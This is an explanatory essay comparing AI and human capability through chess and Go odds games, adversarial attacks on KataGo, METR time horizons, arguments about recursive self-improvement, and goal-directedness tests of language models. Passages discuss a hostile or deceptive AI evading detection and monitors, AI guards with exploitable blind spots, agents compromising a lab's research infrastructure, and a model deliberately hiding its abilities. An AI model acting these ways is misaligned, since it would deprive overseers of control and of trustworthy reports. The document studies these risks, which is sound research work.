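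These results don't refute titotal's general conclusion, because there is always some handicap large enough for a weaker player to beat the engine. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online games, had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess in their life, but beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights.

But odds games do show how badly we can misjudge the material advantage a human needs to beat an engine. titotal, rated 1100, won nine games out of ten against a Stockfish playing without its queen. By late 2025, a human needed to be close to International Master strength to break even with the queenless Leela at blitz. The clock accounts for some of that difference, since titotal mentions no time limit on his own moves. Much of the rest probably comes from Leela's training against humanlike opponents, which needn't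 make an engine better at ordinary chess. An engine's rating in even games is therefore a surprisingly poor guide to how much material it can do without. Even grandmasters, with decades of experience with odds games, would once have thought an extra rook more than enough for a master with plenty of time.

### What helps the human side

Time is the most obvious help. The table gives Leela's rook-odds results at two speeds.

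| Time for the human | Average opponent | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's rating on these results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

The difference is nearly 600 points, or a factor of about thirty in the odds. Leela moved quickly in both sets of games, so most of the difference presumably comes from the humans having longer to think, though the comparison isn't perfect because the opponents were different. From the slower games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that an international master would now break even against Leela with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster with an extra knight.

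Simplifying the position also helps the human, because the engine's superior calculation matters much less when there is little to calculate. In all five human wins at rook odds in Jerusalem, the human found a way into a simpler, winning endgame. The near-beginner who beat Leela when it played without its bishops and knights took the same approach, and said that once Leela had only a king and a rook left, it was possible to check every move it could make.

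Most of the evidence comes from casual online games, which probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that players stop or choose a smaller advantage once they win consistently, while those who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Many players also move as quickly as Leela does, so they play worse than they would against a human. A commenter suspected that people also resign more readily, because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. The Jerusalem games avoid most of these problems, so they deserve more weight than the million or so games that the odds engines had played online by then.

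The same things help people in Go. Players of Go take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points of territory. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns.

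Shin lost the first game. In the second, he chose an opening that settled much of the board early, to leave KataGo less room to catch up, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won by four and a half points after nearly five hours. The newspaper also says that when an AI starts a fight, human players tend to assume it has already worked out the answer, so they avoid fighting and protect their lead. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that Shin won the third game too, and with it the match. In games without a handicap against earlier Go programs, Lee Sedol had lost 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017.

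### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

People can also beat KataGo without a head start, using moves that would lose to a decent amateur. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, discovered this by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but this one learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check what the copy would do in any position.

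The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It worked only when KataGo did little or no searching, and the researchers blocked it with a simple rule about passing. They then trained another attacker against the repaired version. This one gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo detects the danger too late to save the ring and loses a huge group of stones.

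The ring attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to outplay any human. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

Elo ratings assume that a single number per player can predict results, and this attacker breaks that assumption. Its 97% score against KataGo implies a rating about 600 points above KataGo's, but it loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. This circularity is also a problem for the proposal to rank optimisers by putting them in a room together and seeing who wins.

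The ring attack is easy for people to understand. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs for it, each by training new attackers against the repaired program.

KataGo's developer had tried the simplest repair, adding positions from the ring attack to its training. The updated program reliably beat the original attacker. But a new attacker that made bigger rings won 56% of games against the strongest network of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker had found a completely different trick against the December 2023 network, where KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and ends up in serious trouble.

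For the second repair, the researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers but lost 42% of its games to the last attacker, again at 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of its games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096, so the repair gave some protection.

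The third repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a *vision transformer*, in case the original design was causing the problem. The new program played at the level of top professionals but lost 78% of its games against a ring attack.

So at the time of those tests, nobody had fixed the weakness, although attacks took more compute than before. KataGo's training has continued since May 2024, and its newer networks may be harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, and suggested that training against enough different attacks might eventually work.

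A system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that a much less capable opponent can exploit. This could help people control such a system, but the AI systems they may rely on to guard other AI systems could have such weaknesses too.

### From the board to a real conflict

titotal doesn't think that the figures from chess carry over to a conflict between people and an AI. The equivalent of an extra queen would have to be far more than 30% more people, because human generals have often won while vastly outnumbered. In chess both players see the whole board and nobody can invent a new piece. In the real world there is secret information, the range of possible strategies is much wider, and either side may develop new technology. People can also change sides, which an extra queen can't. He accepts that all of this favours the more intelligent party.

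On the other hand, the gap in resources might be far larger than a queen. titotal imagines that people discover a hostile AI early, while it still depends on them for electricity and servers, and that the world's armed forces then combine against it. That AI would be closer to a player with only a king than to one missing a queen. Its position would be much better if people had already put it in charge of power stations, factories or weapons.

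One of his readers objected to the assumption that people would find out early. A human who plays Leela knows that a game has started, whereas detecting a deceptive AI is itself a contest of wits. The reader expected that a superintelligent AI would give no sign of a conflict until it was sure of winning, so humanity would never get to use most of its resources. Another reader pointed out that strategy video games often give the computer large extra resources at the higher difficulty levels, and that good human players, who are the cleverer side, still beat it reliably.

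Kaufman's point that an extra piece hardly helps a young child is at least as important as either of these. titotal could use his extra queen because he already understood chess well, and because humans had centuries to work out that the side with more pieces should trade. Nobody has fought a superhuman AI, so it is hard to say whether we would be more like titotal or the child.

Practice matters too, and it isn't obvious whether people or a hostile AI would get more of it. Leela's developers trained it against imitations of human players, and titotal, playing with an extra rook, needed around fifty games to beat Stockfish. People may not get a second attempt against a hostile AI. But the Go attackers succeeded because they could practise against a fixed copy of their opponent as often as they liked, and AI developers can do the same with their own systems. An AI can't copy human society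 to practise on, though it might learn a great deal from what people have written.

titotal suggests that people might also defeat a very intelligent AI with the help of a weaker one that they can control. The organisers in Jerusalem had to rule out cheating because a player with an extra rook and Stockfish on a phone would almost certainly have beaten Leela. Stockfish would be an ideal helper, since it finds the best move for whoever is using it and has no goals outside the game. A more general AI system might be less dependable, and a stronger opponent could look for a blind spot like KataGo's.

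## How long a task AI can do, and how much of AI research it does

Elo ratings can compare people with engines because the two play each other. Most work has no opponent, so researchers compare AI systems with people at work by giving both the same tasks. Their most common measure is now the *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

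### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check whether the solution is right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the rest of the procedure:

1. METR times skilled people on the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, get much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
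2. The model attempts each task six times, using software that lets it operate a computer. Reviewers look for runs in which it got a good score by cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

We can write the curve as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $b$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $b$ is 1, the model completes half of the two-hour tasks, two-thirds of the one-hour tasks and a third of the four-hour tasks. This is Elo's formula in another form. The model plays against tasks instead of opponents, and longer tasks have higher ratings.

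A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. An AI agent is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's results can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

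In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR's records showed that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

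The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. Paying professionals to spend days on a task is expensive, so in January 2026 METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Ajeya Cotra of METR mentions in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The new tasks were partly meant to fix this.

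ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. An error of that size is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would shift the date on which models reached a given horizon by about four months.

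### What the horizon leaves out

A 27-hour horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of the horizon for other work, such as running a restaurant. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer through its ordinary interface. Horizons also grew exponentially in these domains, but their lengths were very different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

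Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for many purposes. If $b$ is 1 and the 50% horizon is 27 hours, the formula gives an 80% horizon of just under 7 hours and a 99% horizon of 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on how bad a failure would be. A coding agent can often try again, but a system trying to get past its monitors might be caught the first time it fails.

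Programs cannot check the quality of some work, such as the design of new tests for AI systems. METR asked models to design such tests and had its own researchers judge the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems by rewarding it for correct answers, but it is much harder to train one this way to choose a research direction. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are nonetheless improving on tasks that are hard to score.

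Nobody in METR's tests is trying to stop the model, so a long horizon is evidence of what a system can do when left alone (assuming it uses all its ability). That makes it closer to ordinary optimisation power than to Armstrong's opposed version.

### Human hours and bits

METR measures tasks by the human effort they require, which avoids the baseline problem of Yudkowsky's measure. This method requires only people who are willing to attempt the task.

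Human hours also measure difficulty better than bits do. A subtraction and a hard logic problem can both count as twenty bits, but a person solves the first in seconds and might need days for the second. Repetition also raises a score in bits, but it doesn't raise the task length METR assigns. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. It reserves long times for work that people can't easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

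But human completion time can measure only tasks that people can do. Nobody can yet build a butterfly, so that task has no human completion time, and an AI system that built one would have no time horizon for it. This limit is a problem for the premise that AI systems will exceed people in optimisation power, because human hours can show AI systems catching up with people but can't show how far ahead they get at tasks no person can do. A count of bits would be defined for those tasks if we could agree on a baseline.

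Equal steps in the time tasks take humans aren't equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks this problem affects every measure of AI capability, because no benchmark has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for warming. If he is right, the claim that AI capability is growing exponentially has no definite meaning, even if time horizons are growing exponentially.

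### Bostrom's equation

A model that can do a day's programming can help to build the next model. This is where Bostrom's sense of "optimisation power" comes in. His equation in *Superintelligence* is

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power here is design effort weighted by quality, so an hour of work by a brilliant engineer counts for more than an hour by a mediocre one. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of this effort needed to make the system one unit more intelligent.

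Suppose researchers put 100 units of effort a year into an AI system, and each point of intelligence takes 10 units. The system improves by 10 points a year. If the system starts to help and supplies another 100 units a year, it improves by 20 points a year. But if the easy improvements run out and each point now takes 20 units, progress falls back to 10 points a year despite the doubled effort.

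Bostrom was most interested in what happens after the *crossover*, when the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, as the system gets smarter, it supplies more effort to improving itself, which makes it smarter still. How fast it improves depends on recalcitrance. In the table, a system starts at level 1 and does all the work itself, and its effort each year equals its level. Recalcitrance also starts at 1.

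| As the system improves, recalcitrance | Level after 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to its level | 2 | Infinite | – |
| Stays the same | 1.65 | 2.72 | 20.1 |
| Rises in proportion to its level | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Rises with the square of its level | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.65 |

(No real system would become infinitely intelligent after a year. It would run out of something first, and the equation would stop applying.)

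The same feedback loop can therefore produce anything from an explosion to a slowdown. We can't determine from the equation which row applies, and we can't settle it by measurement without a unit of intelligence. If we measured the system's level on a logarithmic scale, the exponential growth in the second row would become a straight line.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on returns

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this at length in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected strong returns, meaning that recalcitrance (the difficulty of making further improvements) would not rise fast enough to cancel the effect of smarter systems doing the research. He developed the case further in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

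Part of his evidence is human evolution. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and natural selection produced the difference in a few million years, without any increase in selection pressure. The result was a species that can go to the moon. If intelligence became steeply harder to improve, evolution should have achieved very little in that time.

He also thinks that past progress is a poor guide, because whatever did the improving stayed much the same. Natural selection didn't improve as brains grew, and engineers still design computer chips with the brains their distant ancestors had. In a 1996 essay, he asked what would happen if computers did the research instead. If computing speed doubles every two years while people do the work, AI researchers running on those computers would also take two years for the first doubling. They would then think twice as fast,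 so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Added together, infinitely many doublings would take four years.

This relies on every doubling needing the same amount of research. If each doubling needs twice as much as the last, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra work, and speed keeps doubling every two years.

Hanson read the human case differently. People with modern brains lived for a very long time without achieving much more than other animals, and he thinks their ability to share and accumulate what they learned eventually set them apart. In his view, most innovation consists of many small improvements by many people, and a mind is similarly a large collection of useful parts with no master insight behind it. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools.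 The team produced the mouse and early hypertext but didn't outpace everyone else.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because the tools left most of the thinking to the same human brains. That is reasonable, because if a tool does a tenth of a job instantly and people still have to do the other nine-tenths, the job gets done only 11% faster. But by the same reasoning, the argument from feedback works only if AI takes over nearly all of the research, including the parts it is worst at.

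Hanson pointed out that the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and has doubled about every fifteen years under industry, and he thought another such jump in the growth rate was possible. But he doubted that a single project could outgrow the rest of the world combined. His position is compatible with people falling behind AI systems in general, as long as no one system leaves all the others behind.

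### How much of the research AI now does

In 2008 neither side had any AI systems doing research to measure, but now some exist. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. However, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

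The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day.

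A success rate of 46% puts the 50% point at around two to four hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam made a similar comparison at 80% reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). The horizons he extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Some of this gap is expected. Researchers' requests can be vague or depend on things the agent hasn't been told, and some may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. METR designs its tasks to avoid these problems. It also times people who are new to the project, and they take longer than insiders would. But AI research consists largely of messy requests, so the internal figures are the better guide to how much AI adds to the effort in Bostrom's equation.

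More effort does not necessarily mean faster progress. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But by the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building newer AI systems as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

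An interview is weak evidence, and the company may have changed its mind as newer results came in. But both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, a lab may need more help from AI just to keep its old pace, as in the third row of the table, where effort and recalcitrance rise together.

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from a third company, Anthropic. METR spent months investigating there and concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the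 evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If the estimate is right, AI must be adding far more than twice the labour. Cotra works through the reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), without having seen the redacted parts:

- Capability depends on algorithms and on the computing power used for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster than before, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the total to go twice as fast.
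- Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes still more labour, maybe ten times as much as people alone would supply.

She calls the last figure very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. In Bostrom's terms, if we count only labour as optimisation power, it has risen tenfold while the rate of progress has doubled, so recalcitrance is five times what it would otherwise have been. This gives Hanson some support, since bottlenecks and harder problems are absorbing most of the extra effort. It also supports Yudkowsky's claim that the feedback would eventually be strong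 enough to matter.

### How fast a gap could open

People's abilities change very little from year to year, so a gap between AI systems and people can open even if AI progress doesn't accelerate. Acceleration shortens the time people have to notice and respond. If METR's doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the time horizon will be about ten times as long in a year, but if it falls to 1.8 months, the horizon will be about a hundred times as long. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

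That extrapolation could easily fail. It assumes that each improvement in AI speeds up the next, which Google DeepMind's October finding gives some reason to doubt. The work that AI does worst will also become the main bottleneck as AI takes over everything else. OpenAI expects both this and a tighter limit from computing power. Under some reasonable estimates, people would still have only months to respond.

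People can also deliberately reduce the effort going into AI, but restricting one model can leave the total almost unchanged. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it added safeguards. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved most of their work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

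## Testing whether language models pursue goals with all the ability they have

An AI system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Time horizons can't distinguish the two, because they depend only on whether the system succeeded. A lost chess game is ambiguous in the same way, since the loser could be a bored grandmaster or a beginner trying as hard as possible.

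*Goal-directedness* is how much of its ability a system uses to pursue a given goal. The control argument depends on a system having both high ability and high goal-directedness. A very able system that uses little of its ability is unlikely to overcome people's attempts to stop it, and a weak system can't, however goal-directed it is.

### Stacking blocks

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tried to measure goal-directedness separately from ability. They gave language models a simulated table with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The model isn't told the heights, but it can measure each block any number of times. The readings are typically off by about 10%, so a careful model will measure each block several times.

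The scoring works as follows:

1. The model estimates the height of a single block, as a task by itself, and the researchers record its errors over many runs.
2. A simulation predicts how well the model would do if it used this skill fully. It gives every block an estimated height with an error drawn from the first step, stacks the two blocks that seem tallest, and records the tower's true height.
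3. The researchers compare the model's real towers with this prediction, and with towers made of two random blocks.

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{random}}{\text{predicted} - \text{random}}$$

A model that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that does as well as its skills allow scores 1. With five blocks, a random two-block tower averages 15 cm and the best possible one averages 17.5 cm. Suppose model A is expected to average 17 cm, given how well it measures blocks, but its towers average 16.5 cm. It scores 1.5/2, or 0.75. Model B is worse at measuring, so it is expected to average only 16 cm, and it scores 1 because its towers reach that average. Model B is therefore more goal-directed, even though model A builds taller towers.

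There were four tasks in all.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower without knowing the heights | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, and then build the towers | The same three, plus building a requested arrangement |
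| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

In Plan and Execute, the environment replaces one in five of the model's actions with a random one and sometimes adds an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to its replies.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell clearly short of full goal-directedness, a score of 1, on Information Gathering and the Combined task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their true scores could have been 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

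The scores depended on how well each model did relative to its abilities, not on performance alone. OpenAI's GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building a requested arrangement when they had nothing else to do, but no better than the other models at Plan and Execute, so their goal-directedness was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on that task, but scored very highly because they did about as well as their skills allowed.

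The models ranked similarly across the four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a task where a tower falls down partway through and the model can rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what its skills predicted.

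The models may have scored low because they get worse as a conversation gets longer. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the component tasks one after another in a single long conversation. The models usually did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so conversation length can't fully explain the low scores.

It is harder to rule out that the models were pursuing a different goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be doing what it was trained to do. The score covers only the goal in the instructions, so a low score could come from a model that makes little effort or from one that is working hard towards another goal, and these two cases have very different implications for control.

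A score of 1 is also ambiguous, because a model that held back equally on the component tasks and the whole task would look fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. That seems reasonable for a model that cuts corners, but it would fail for one that was deliberately hiding its abilities.

Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025. They also tried reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but dropped them because the models kept making up the environment's responses. Nobody seems to have published results from the same tests for newer models. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, so they may well use more of their ability.

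### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* introduced an earlier measure, which scores a goal by how well the goal predicts what a system does and doesn't test component skills. On this measure, a mouse that runs towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits.

To make the prediction, we assume that the system is as random as it could be while still achieving the goal as well as it does. This is the *principle of maximum entropy*, which adds no assumption beyond the goal. For a single decision, it gives each option a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ measures how strongly the system favours better options. We used the same weighting in the junction example, but here we fit $\beta$ to the behaviour.

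If getting the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and missing it −1, then $\beta = 0.69$ gives odds of four to one in favour of the cheese, which matches a mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time. The average log-probability of its moves is then −0.72 bits, compared with −1 bit for guessing. The score is the difference, 0.28 bits.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* applies this to an agent crossing a small grid next to a cliff in gusts of wind. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 50%, the score fell by more than 90%. In another experiment, the agent always played optimally, but its target was enlarged from one square to four. The score halved because more ways of moving reach the larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

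Everitt, who worked on both measures, and his later colleagues object that scores like this one mix up goal-directedness with ability. One mouse might always follow its nose, but have a nose that is right only 60% of the time. Another might have a perfect nose but little interest in cheese, and also go the right way 60% of the time. If we record only where the cheese was and which way each mouse went, both score about 0.03 bits. If we also record what each mouse smelled, the first scores a full bit, because every move it made matched what it smelled.

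Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried the equivalent with a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, navigate to a target square on a fully visible grid. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% on 15-by-15 grids. The researchers then trained a separate small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity.

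The reconstructed maps were blurry, but they usually placed the model and the target close to their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so many of the model's mistakes may have come from a poor picture of the grid. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of the matches must be accidental: two of the four directions can easily be right on a wrong map. The researchers also altered the model's activity at a single layer, at the points where they had read off the maps, and its moves did not change, so the maps may not guide them.

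The same model sometimes picked up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a habit from training was interfering with its pursuit of the goal in its instructions.

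### What the observer has to choose

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* tests the prediction-based measure on odd cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, no way of moving finds it better than any other, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wanders at random. The same happens if we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

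*Measuring Goal-Directedness* includes a proof that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, which seems to deal with these cases. The critics answer that zero is also the highest possible score for such a goal, so every behaviour counts as maximally goal-directed. They think Everitt and colleagues' approach might do better because it takes ability into account. But if nothing the mouse does makes a difference, its predicted result equals the result of acting at random, and the formula divides zero by zero.

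*Measuring Goal-Directedness* recommends reading its score as an amount of evidence that a system pursues a goal. Zero is then a sensible score for a mouse in a grid with no cheese, because we have no evidence that it wants cheese, though it might still run for some if we put it there. This seriously limits the score's use for questions of control. An AI system with no way to affect the power grid will score zero for every goal concerning the power grid, and we can't infer from that score what it would do if someone connected it.

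A more troublesome objection is that goals can be more or less specific. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. The same problem arose in the cliff experiment when the target covered four squares. The agent headed for the nearest ones, and a goal that the researchers' algorithm fitted to its behaviour scored almost twice as high as its actual goal. We would have to see what the agent did when the nearest squares were out of reach to know which goal described it better.

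The critics also put two mice in the grid. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, we have to decide whether the mice are cooperating or competing before we can calculate what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. Even then, the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. AI agents often work with people and with other agents, so this problem also arises in practice.

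*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that no measure can avoid choices like these. It lists four of them:

- Where the agent ends. A person feeling their way with a stick could be an agent with or without the stick.
- What counts as the source of an action. A wrecking ball makes a wall fall, while a bird flaps its own wings, but the answer depends on which causes we include in our model.
- What counts as a real goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
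- What counts as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive in one sense, and completely rigid in another.

The block-stacking results depend on whether the agent includes the software around the model. If a developer put a model inside a simple program that required ten measurements per block, the combined system would probably score higher, though the model would be the same. Companies sell AI agents as models wrapped in software of this kind, so tests of the model alone may understate how persistently the product pursues a goal.

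The measurements are still useful because people who make the same choices will get the same result, just as people who agree on a frame of reference will measure the same speed. Once we fix the system, the goal and the variables, the prediction-based score measures how much evidence the behaviour gives for that goal over random action. We can't use it to determine which goal a system "really" has, or how the system will behave in a new situation. It also requires running alternative behaviours in the same environment, which has so far limited it to toy problems.

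The block-stacking results are more robust, because the tests compare a model with itself. Whichever frame we choose, the models measured less carefully when measuring was part of a larger task. The exact scores depend on how the researchers divided up each task, and all the tasks involved blocks, so it would be rash to apply them to other work. But the tests show that a model can have a skill and fail to use it when a larger goal calls for it.

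### Random errors and systematic errors

A system that falls short may do so in the same way every time, or differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to find which is more common as models become more capable and tasks get harder. They ran each model at least 30 times on every question and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

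*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their average. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. The table shows this calculation for a question with four options, using squared errors.

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong option every time | 2 | 0 | 0% |
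| Right 40% of the time, each wrong option 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Right 90% of the time, one wrong option 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

(Their main results use a version based on KL divergence, but squared errors gave the same pattern.)

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025. They answered science and general-knowledge questions, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions such as whether they would accept changes to their goals.

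On all of these, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, though both halves were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can, so the scatter might come from the questions rather than the models.

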